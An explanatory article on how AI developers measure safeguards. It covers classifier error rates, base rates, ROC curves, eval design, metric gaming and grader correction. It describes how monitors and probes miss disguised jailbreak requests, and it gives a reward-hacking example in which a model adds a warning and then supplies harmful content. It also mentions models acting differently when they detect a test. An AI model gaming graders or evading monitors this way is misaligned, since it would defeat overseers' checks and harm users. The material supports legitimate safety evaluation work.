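# Measuring AI safeguards: performance, undetected failures and risk

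## What is a safeguards system, and what do its error rates mean?

A safeguards system is the set of measures that an AI developer puts around a model to prevent, detect and respond to harmful use. The models are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for users. Most use is harmless, but some people ask for help with fraud, malware, or chemical or biological weapons. Developers cannot read every conversation, and a model that refused every request that sounded dangerous would be useless to a toxicologist or a security engineer. Developers therefore use several imperfect measures in sequence, and they need to know how often each one misses harmful use and how often it interferes with harmless use.

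Most of the vocabulary for describing safeguards and their error rates comes from older fields that look for rare things in large populations, such as medical screening. The definitions are easy to misread because harmful use is so rare that even when a safeguard has excellent test results, almost all of its alarms can be false.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Each measure in the system is a safeguard layer, and the earliest layer, account checks, acts before a user types a prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and in April 2026 the company began asking some users to verify their identity, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). An account's status can also change how later layers treat it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which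 covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, describes manual vetting that exempts some users from the company's real-time blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, says that accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses more. Account checks can record failed verifications, refused sign-ups and a risk tier, but not what a rejected person would have asked.

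The request then reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI tested this layer with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) and found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber set, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal is logged only as text, without a score, so a grader (a person or another model) has to read the reply to determine whether the model refused and whether it should have.

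Classifiers are models that score requests to the main model and its replies for harmfulness, and flag or block those that score above a set threshold. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one classifier for the user's input and another that filters the reply while the main model is still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pair with classifiers that score the reply together with the prompt. The final version at Anthropic has two stages. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and needs very little compute, scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Anthropic can also respond to a flag by adding instructions that steer the reply instead of blocking it. Classifiers leave a more detailed record than any other layer because they score every exchange.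 If a team stores these scores, it can apply a stricter threshold to last month's traffic and see which exchanges would have been flagged.

No user is waiting when logs are reviewed later, so the review can use larger, slower classifiers, which can therefore outperform the real-time ones, according to Anthropic's Level 3 report. Reviewers can also look across conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries by account, which can expose an influence operation whose individual messages all look ordinary. This layer can record harm that the earlier ones let through, provided someone examines the relevant logs.

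The last steps in a safeguards system are banning accounts and reporting content. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts from July to December 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, along with 5,005 pieces of content reported to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. There was about one overturned ban for every 850 bans, but this is not the rate of mistaken bans, because there were only about 4 appeals for every 100 bans and a mistaken ban that is never appealed is not counted. The total number of bans is not a count of harmful use either, because accounts are also banned when the user is under 18 or signed up from an unsupported country. The total could rise because abuse increased or because detection improved.

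No layer records the harm that all of them missed. Estimating it takes separate sampling of ordinary traffic.

### Four outcomes and five rates

For a single layer or the whole system, each case ends in one of four ways. The safeguard catches harm (a true positive, TP), misses harm (a false negative, FN), blocks harmless use (a false positive, FP) or allows harmless use (a true negative, TN). The standard rates are all ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

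| Rate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful cases that the safeguard catches |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of harmful cases that it misses; one minus recall |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all cases | share of all traffic that is harmful, caught or not |

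The denominators matter more than the names. Recall concerns only harmful cases, and the false positive rate only harmless ones, so neither changes when harmful use becomes rarer, provided that the cases within each group stay the same. Precision mixes the two groups. With prevalence written as π, it follows from the other rates:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

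Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 harmless ones each day. Its classifier has a recall of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the harmful conversations, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
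| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 10,095, or 0.94%. For each harmful conversation that the classifier flags, it flags about 105 harmless ones.

A vendor could correctly describe this same classifier as "99.9% accurate", because it reaches the right verdict in 9,989,995 of 10 million cases. But a program that never flags anything would be 99.999% accurate, because it is right in all 9,999,900 harmless cases. Accuracy counts every case equally, and so few cases here are harmful that it is roughly 100% minus the false positive rate. If the classifier's recall fell from 95% to zero and nothing else changed, its accuracy would drop by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

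Whether a precision of 0.94% is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the classifier only blocks a reply, one in a thousand harmless conversations is wrongly refused, which a developer may well accept. If a person reads every flagged conversation at three minutes each, that takes about 500 hours a day. Automatic bans would be indefensible, since around 99% of them would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. The flag is still very useful for selecting conversations to check again, because about 1 in 106 flagged conversations is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 overall. Two-stage designs rely on this difference, though how much the second stage adds depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes.

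The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the flags to be correct at this prevalence. As a rule of thumb, false positives outnumber true positives whenever the false positive rate exceeds prevalence times recall.

### Why test results look better than deployment

A classifier's precision depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are harmful. The same classifier has a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half of the cases are harmful, 91% when 1% are harmful, and 49% when 0.1% are. Psychologists and statisticians call the mistake of ignoring prevalence the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980.

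Published evaluations of AI safeguards make this mistake easy to make. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports an audit of eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of compromised or abnormal behaviour in the records of AI agents. These agents are models that act through tools such as e-mail or a web browser. In test sets that contained both normal and abnormal records, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. The researchers then trained their own detectors and calculated how they would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. One detector had a precision of 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.80 on a test set in which half the sessions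 were hijacked.

Even 2% is high compared with the rate in the worked example. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict a model's unethical actions before it takes them, assumes a rate of 8%. It takes this figure from the rate of malicious user queries, as the closest available proxy. It requires a false negative rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, which it describes as lenient, and concludes that no model it tested achieved the balance needed for real deployment.

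These calculations assume that prevalence is known, but in practice a team has to estimate it with a labeller that also makes errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when violations are rare, most of the error in that estimate comes from the labeller's false positives.

A classifier's false positive rate depends on which harmless cases it is tested on, and its miss rate likewise depends on the harmful cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts but 6.7% of legitimate security questions, such as requests to explain a famous breach. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests and 42% of requests that another model had disguised. A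 claim that a classifier has "91% recall" is therefore incomplete without a description of the harmful cases it was tested on.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the classifier acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless use. Raising it does the opposite. At a lower threshold, the classifier in the example might have 99% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It would then catch four more harmful conversations a day and flag 90,000 more harmless ones. At a higher threshold, it might have 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, which means 30 misses and 1,000 false flags a day, with a precision of 6.5%. To choose among these three settings of the same classifier, the developer has to judge how bad a miss is compared with a false flag.

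Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, express that judgement as numbers. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, in which false positives on ordinary prompts get a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. These weights can still treat a missed attack as much worse than a false positive, because attacks are rare. If 1 prompt in 100,000 were an attack, one percentage point on the false positive rate would affect about 100,000 times as many prompts as one point on the false negative rate. Weights of 10 to 1 would then treat one missed attack as about as bad as 10,000 wrongly flagged prompts. They give false positives on legitimate security questions a weight of only 2, on the view that flagging those occasionally is acceptable, though a security professional might disagree.

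Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compare how many attacks get through. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 design. Deployed classifiers therefore run at the very low end of the false positive range. A flag rate differs from a false positive rate because some flags are correct, but the two are nearly equal when harm is rare enough (0.101% and 0.1% in the worked example). A developer can then use the flag rate as a good approximation of the false positive rate without labelling anything. Recall can't be estimated this way, because measuring it requires a set of cases already known to be harmful.

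Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier or a better-trained model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and also makes fewer unnecessary refusals. Retraining does not always reduce both types of error, however. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

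### ROC curves, and what the area under them hides

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's recall on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left, where the classifier flags almost nothing, and a lax one gives a point near the top right. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, while random guessing produces a curve along the diagonal.

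Researchers often summarize the curve with one number, the area under it (AUROC or AUC). The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. This is a convenient way to compare classifiers before choosing a threshold.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing rankings but less useful for predicting what share of alarms will be correct. The agent detector with a precision of 0.076 had an AUROC of 0.879. In the same study, a released monitor called AlignmentCheck reached 0.930 when it ran on an open model, but its standard decision rule would still have a precision of only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict violent offending. With an AUROC of about 0.70, a "high-risk" label is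 right roughly 70% of the time if half of the people assessed go on to offend, and roughly 10% of the time if 3% do.

Even if readers account for prevalence, the area under the ROC curve can hide important differences between classifiers. It averages recall equally over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a classifier that may flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic operates only in the leftmost thousandth of the plot. Two classifiers could have identical curves except in that range, where one reaches 95% recall and the other catches nothing. Their areas would differ by less than 0.001, and most papers would report them as tied. In the worked example, the first would stop 95 harmful conversations a day and the second none.

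A classifier with a larger area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can still be the worse one at the threshold in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read an agent's internal activations, describes training a monitor to do well only at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant to keep false positives under 10%, recall rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and false positives fell. This one case is enough to show that AUROC and performance at a given threshold can move in opposite directions. It is weak evidence for the training method, because the researchers had already looked at the test results and a version aimed at 5% did much worse than the original (recall dropped from 0.719 to 0.574).

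The usual remedy is to report recall at a stated low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and to draw the curve on logarithmic axes so that its left edge is readable. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. In a test set of 1,000 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm, so one more would double the rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero. Abbasi and colleagues stopped at a prevalence of 1% because their pools of test cases were too small to go lower. Live traffic can supply millions of harmless conversations, but known harmful ones are scarce and come largely from people whom developers have asked to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes and classifiers on about 7,000 such exchanges.

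## How do safety teams choose what to measure?

To calculate a classifier's recall, a team needs a set of harmful cases. Someone has to decide what belongs in that set, which replies count as failures, and how many failures are enough to delay a release. Careful measurement won't fix a mistake in these decisions. Anthropic similarly explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

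An evaluation, or eval, is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does. Anthropic separates safety evals from capability tests. A safety eval measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. It can cover requests for something harmful and innocent questions that could lead to harm, such as one about the right dose of a drug.

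### From a harm to a number

Business Standard describes an Anthropic test scenario that shows why the order of the decisions matters. A simulated user plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the plan is clear only from the whole conversation.

To find out how its safeguards handle this, a team would first name the harm and the actor. The harm is that bereaved people lose money to someone who used the model to deceive them. The actor might be a patient fraudster working alone, with an ordinary account and no technical skill. If the team doesn't name an actor, it can later claim success against whichever kind of fraudster its safeguards happened to stop.

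Next the team defines the safeguard's goal, which is that the system must not give this person usable help with deceiving victims at any point in a conversation. Evidence of failure is a transcript with at least one reply that gives such help, and the metric is the share of test conversations that contain one. Anthropic scores its simulated conversations this way, failing the whole conversation if one reply is inappropriate.

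If the team had started from the metric instead, it might have chosen the share of individual replies that are acceptable, because that is easy to compute from logs. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, that share is 98%. But 18% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and this is the figure relevant to the requirement.

Finally, the team decides which results trigger which actions. For example, it might delay the release if more than 1% of test conversations fail. The team should write these rules down before it sees the results, because people who want to ship a product can talk themselves into accepting a bad result.

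Anthropic set a criterion for success in advance for its own red-teaming. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that at least matched all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic said it would judge success with a report comparing the two sets of findings in aggregate. In October, it declared the goal met. Publishing the criterion more than seven months early made it hard to swap for an easier one, but the criterion contained no number and left Anthropic a good deal of discretion in grading itself.

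Thresholds for dangerous capabilities have drawn more criticism. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next biological threshold, but asked how much higher the estimate would have to be to count as crossing it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety.

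The first run of a new test often shows that the test is broken, so a rigid trigger can force a needless delay because of faulty grading. A team can account for this by allowing changes to the trigger, provided that it records the old value, the new value and the reason before the next results arrive.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The main published procedure for this work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the procedure's five steps, and *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets them out in detail, along with a template of questions for developers.

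A developer begins by stating the requirements its safeguards must meet. AISI suggests turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards, so that "users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model". Under the rewritten rule, the company has to count such an attack as a safeguard failure and can't just blame the user. AISI also recommends naming the threat actors and stating any assumptions.

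The developer then draws up a safeguards plan. AISI sorts the safeguards into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people with access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep threat actors out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups effective over time, and they are the easiest to leave unmeasured. One possible metric for them is the number of days between the first report of a new jailbreak and a working fix.

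After that, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from red-teaming, from running the safeguards on existing datasets, or from automated attacks by other AI systems. Existing datasets are cheap and make it easy to compare results from month to month, but they contain only tricks that were known when the datasets were compiled. A red team can find new ones, though its results depend on how skilled it is and how much time it has.

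AISI thinks it is important for third parties to gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer gathered. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic said it did this because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of that information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

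The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was robust at release. A recall of 95% measured in March may not hold against later attacks. In the fifth step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI encourages developers to have third parties critique this justification and to publish it, redacted if necessary. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on the same five steps to argue that risk is below a stated level.

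AISI designed the process to work across many kinds of threat, so developers still have to choose the metrics and pass marks. Two companies could follow all five steps and publish figures that can't be compared. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts.

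### Does the test measure what it claims to?

AISI's wording, "safeguards must prevent", suits misuse, where the ideal outcome is that the user gets nothing. It suits self-harm less well, because the person at risk is usually the user. Anthropic uses this case in its November paper to show how a plausible metric can mislead. A model that refuses every message about suicide would score excellently on a refusal test, but it would turn away people in crisis without offering support or pointing them towards human help. Anthropic counts this as a failure in itself, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

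Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. They developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Safety is a similar kind of concept. A refusal rate is evidence about safety only to the extent that refusing is the safe thing to do. That is a fair assumption when someone asks how to build a nerve agent, but a bad one when someone says they want to die. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis recommends asking two questions about AI safety evaluations that she learned to ask about biology papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support?

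A test can lack construct validity in several ways. It may leave out part of the phenomenon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing tests arguably miss the physical obstacles to making a bioweapon, so high scores are not strong evidence that a model would enable an amateur to make one. (Epoch AI still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions, given how little the tests could settle.)

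A test may also combine behaviors that don't always occur together. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. A single score for "crisis handling" could have hidden that difference.

Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, though one might expect a model to behave better when it detects a test. Still, models that did better on the test tended to do better in production. A team could use such a test to choose between two models, but not to predict how often either will misbehave in production.

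What a team measures also depends on the type of claim it wants to make. Business Standard reports that Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which assess whether a particular change altered that behaviour. If harmful replies fall by half in the month after a new classifier goes live, the classifier may be responsible, or a group of abusers may have moved to another service. To attribute the fall to the classifier, the team needs to run the same cases with and without it.

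*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often researchers address these problems. The Oxford-led team searched 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the articles using a common questionnaire.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
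|---|---|
| Authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| Authors give evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Authors choose test items at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Authors report uncertainty or use a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions behind the 78.2% concerned contested concepts, which makes that figure less reassuring. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example and say that benchmarks for alignment (whether models behave as people intend) often have this problem.

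The exact percentages are uncertain, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the 16% figure for reporting uncertainty is so far below 100% that a large gap would remain even if reviewers disagreed about many papers. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, mostly about capabilities. It leaves out developers' internal tests, which inform many of their decisions about safeguards and could be better or worse than the published ones.

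### When the metric becomes a target

A metric can lose its construct validity once people are rewarded for improving their scores on it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose a company rewards its safety team for the number of accounts it bans, and every classifier flag leads to a ban. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million daily conversations, moving to the lower threshold would raise bans from about 10,000 a day to about 100,000, but the number of harmful conversations caught would rise only from 95 to 99. The team's ban count would increase tenfold, almost entirely because it was banning people who did nothing wrong. The team would also have little reason to stop banned people from signing up again, since it could ban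 their new accounts and count those bans too.

Other targets distort behaviour differently. If managers reward a low rate of user complaints, the easiest response is to raise the threshold and let more harm through. Reviewers who have to close cases quickly will spend less time on the difficult ones. A team that wants a low jailbreak success rate can get it by hiring a weaker red team.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of 90%, and test them all on the same 200 harmful cases. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 94% by luck alone, and the engineers will ship that version and report that score. Bean and colleagues describe the same process across a whole research field, where people who keep working to improve on a popular benchmark select techniques that suit that test.

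A model in training may learn to earn a passing score without learning the behaviour the test is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the grader (another model, in many evals) passes any reply that contains a warning, training can produce a model that adds a warning and then gives the harmful information anyway.

The most common remedy is to pair each metric with another that gets worse when someone games the first. Anthropic recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second. Overturned bans are a poor partner for total bans because so few banned users appeal that most mistakes would never show up. Having a second reviewer check a random sample of bans would be better. Recall and precision on the same test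 set also make a poor pair if the worry is overfitting, because both improve when engineers tune the classifier on that set.

Breaking results down by group can reveal failures hidden by an average. Suppose a self-harm safeguard fails in 2% of test conversations overall. If 95% of the conversations are in English and fail at a rate of 1.5%, the other 5% fail at a rate of 11.5%. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, recommends reporting results by severity and accounting for region and language, because slang, crisis services and cultural norms differ. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a team checks 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of crossing its trigger by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64%. When a single group does, a sensible response is to test more cases from that group before changing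 the product.

The team can guard against overfitting by keeping a held-out test set that its engineers never see or tune on, as Bean and colleagues recommend for benchmarks in general. Someone outside the engineering team should hold the set and run it only for decisions such as a release, since every reported score reveals a little about what works. The set also needs fresh cases from time to time. Anthropic's method of having one model play the user also helps, because the conversations develop differently on every run and engineers can't simply prepare for a fixed list of prompts.

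### A metric set for a self-harm safeguard

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot for adults. It wants to avoid two harms: the chatbot encouraging or assisting someone's suicide, and a person in crisis asking for help and getting none. The actor is an ordinary user in distress, who is not trying to defeat any safeguard and may never mention suicide directly. The company therefore requires the chatbot never to provide methods or encouragement, to respond with care, and to help the person reach human support.

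In research published in August 2026, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 variants of AI models, and scored 14 behaviours that it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they still helped with creative writing when details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. A test limited to explicit encouragement would give nearly every recent model the same excellent score. Safety teams should keep that test in case the behaviour returns, but look for differences between models in the less obvious cases.

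Transluce also found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the developer interface. A company that relies on such a banner has to test the app, where the banner appears.

The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real company would set them with clinicians.

| Metric | Purpose | Weakness | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
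| Harmful help: share of simulated crisis conversations in which any reply gives methods or encouragement | Detect the worst failure | Close to zero for recent models, so it rarely separates them | One confirmed case in 1,000 conversations: stop the release and fix the cause |
| Referral: share of simulated crisis conversations in which the chatbot helps the user to reach human support | Check that the chatbot acts on distress as well as noticing it | Rises if the chatbot adds a helpline number to every reply | Below 95%: delay the release |
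| Quality of support: share of crisis conversations that clinicians rate as caring and appropriate | Catch flat refusals and mechanical replies | Slow, expensive and partly subjective | Below 90%, or clearly worse than the current model: retrain |
| Overreaction: share of harmless conversations, such as a history essay or a novel, in which the chatbot refuses or gives a crisis message | Expose a chatbot that treats every mention of suicide as an emergency | Depends heavily on which harmless cases the team picks | Above 3%: adjust before release |
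| Worst group: lowest referral rate in any language, age band or level of severity | Find people whom the average hides | Small groups give noisy results | Below 90%: test 500 more cases from that group, and delay its launch if the result holds |
| Live failures: crises in a random sample of real conversations that the chatbot handled badly | Check the simulations against real use | Crises are rare, and reading such conversations intrudes on privacy | One severe case: review it within a day and add similar cases to the tests |

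The team can check its set of measures by imagining how someone would game it. A chatbot that refuses every message about suicide passes on harmful help but fails on quality and overreaction. One that adds a helpline number to every reply passes on referral but fails on overreaction. A chatbot tuned to permit dark fiction does well on overreaction but may start to help with a story that is really a farewell note. The current measures catch this only if the simulated crisis conversations include such stories, so the team should write some with clinicians and keep them in the held-out set.

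The thresholds also determine how much testing the team has to do. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 different test cases when each is a long conversation, and at least 1,000 when each is a single question and answer. With 100 conversations, a chatbot whose true referral rate is 93% would reach the 95% pass mark about 29% of the time. With 1,000 conversations, the chance falls below 1%. If the company can run only 100, it could require a score of 98% or 99% instead, though this would sometimes delay a chatbot that was good enough.

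## How reliable are the labels and tests behind the metrics?

In each test conversation, a grader decides whether the chatbot failed. The grader is usually another language model, because people can't read thousands of transcripts each time a team changes a safeguard. Like a classifier, it can miss real failures or mark acceptable responses as failures. When a team reports that 4% of attacks succeeded, 4% is the share the grader marked as successes, which may differ from the share that actually succeeded.

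### How often a grader is wrong

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks. Its grader combines three scores from a small OpenAI model: how fully a reply complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is, and how many items it contains from a prepared list of harmful details. The grader counts a reply as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores reach their thresholds. To check the grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand.

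| | Grader: jailbreak | Grader: no jailbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: jailbreak | 188 | 58 | 246 |
| Human label: no jailbreak | 8 | 346 | 354 |
| Total | 196 | 404 | 600 |

The grader agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of replies. Its false positive rate was 2.3% (8 of 354), but its false negative rate was 23.6% (58 of 246). The design makes this imbalance likely, since a real jailbreak has to pass three thresholds and the grader misses it if it fails any one of them. The grader missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology and 11% of those in cybersecurity.

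Human labels contain errors too. A second person labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Roughly 43% of replies were labelled jailbreaks in FAR.AI's first round. Two people who each applied that label to 43% of replies at random would agree about 51% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap to perfect agreement the labellers closed, so a kappa of 0.80 means they agreed on about 90% of replies. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.71 between the grader and the first human labels, so the grader agreed with a human labeller somewhat less than a second human did.

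The published error rates are probably slightly too low. In the first round, the grader's verdicts differed from the human labels on 84 replies, which gave error rates of 2.9% and 28.5%. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the grader on 18. They didn't relabel the 516 replies on which the grader and the first labeller had agreed, so any mistakes the two shared are still in the data.

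The labellers were also experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. They checked whether a technical reply was specific enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct, so a detailed recipe that wouldn't work could still count as a jailbreak.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

A team that knows its grader's error rates can estimate the true failure rate. The failures that the grader reports are the real ones it catches plus the harmless replies it wrongly flags:

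observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

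Correcting for FAR.AI's error rates turns an observed jailbreak rate of 40% into (0.40 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 51%. The same correction turns an observed rate of 2% into slightly less than zero, which is impossible for a true rate. The grader would flag 2.3% of replies even if all of them were harmless, so a team that observes 2% can't tell whether the true rate is above zero.

This grader overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it when the true rate is higher, so raw scores make strong and weak safeguards look more alike than they are. If the grader's error rates are the same for two models, the observed gap between their failure rates is only about three quarters of the real one.

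The error rates are estimates too, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the 40% came from 1,000 replies, the corrected figure would be 51%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. With a million replies, the margin would still be about 4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 600 human labels. Automatic grading is cheap, so many teams would learn more from extra human labels than from extra test runs.

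The choice of replies to label also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten replies of each type, and then labelling more of whichever type contributes more uncertainty. For a model that rarely fails, this is usually the harmless type, because an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate moves the corrected result by more than a point, while the same error in the false negative rate hardly changes it.

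### Why error rates may not carry over

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in the new test as in the sample used to check it. The way a team draws that sample can make this assumption false. FAR.AI took 400 of its 600 replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models it could often jailbreak, and chose them so that the grader had flagged about half. Of the 194 flagged replies, 188 were real jailbreaks, and so were 58 of the 206 replies that the grader had not flagged.

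Suppose that in an ordinary test run the grader flags only 20% of these models' replies. If the flagged and unflagged replies resemble those in the sample, the jailbreaks it catches make up about 19% of all replies and the ones it misses about 23%. The true jailbreak rate would then be about 42%, with the grader missing more than half of the jailbreaks, but the formula with the published error rates gives 24%. A team can avoid this problem by validating its grader on a random sample of replies, or by reweighting the sample to match the proportions of flagged and unflagged replies in the test run.

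The grader's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of replies if the grader's verdict depends only on whether a reply is really a failure. But a grader might miss more failures from a model that writes in an unfamiliar style. Suppose it flags 20% of model A's replies and 18% of model B's. Correcting both rates with FAR.AI's error rates gives 24% and 21%, so B looks safer. If the grader misses half of B's failures, though, B's true rate is 33%, and a team relying on the shared correction would pick the less safe model.

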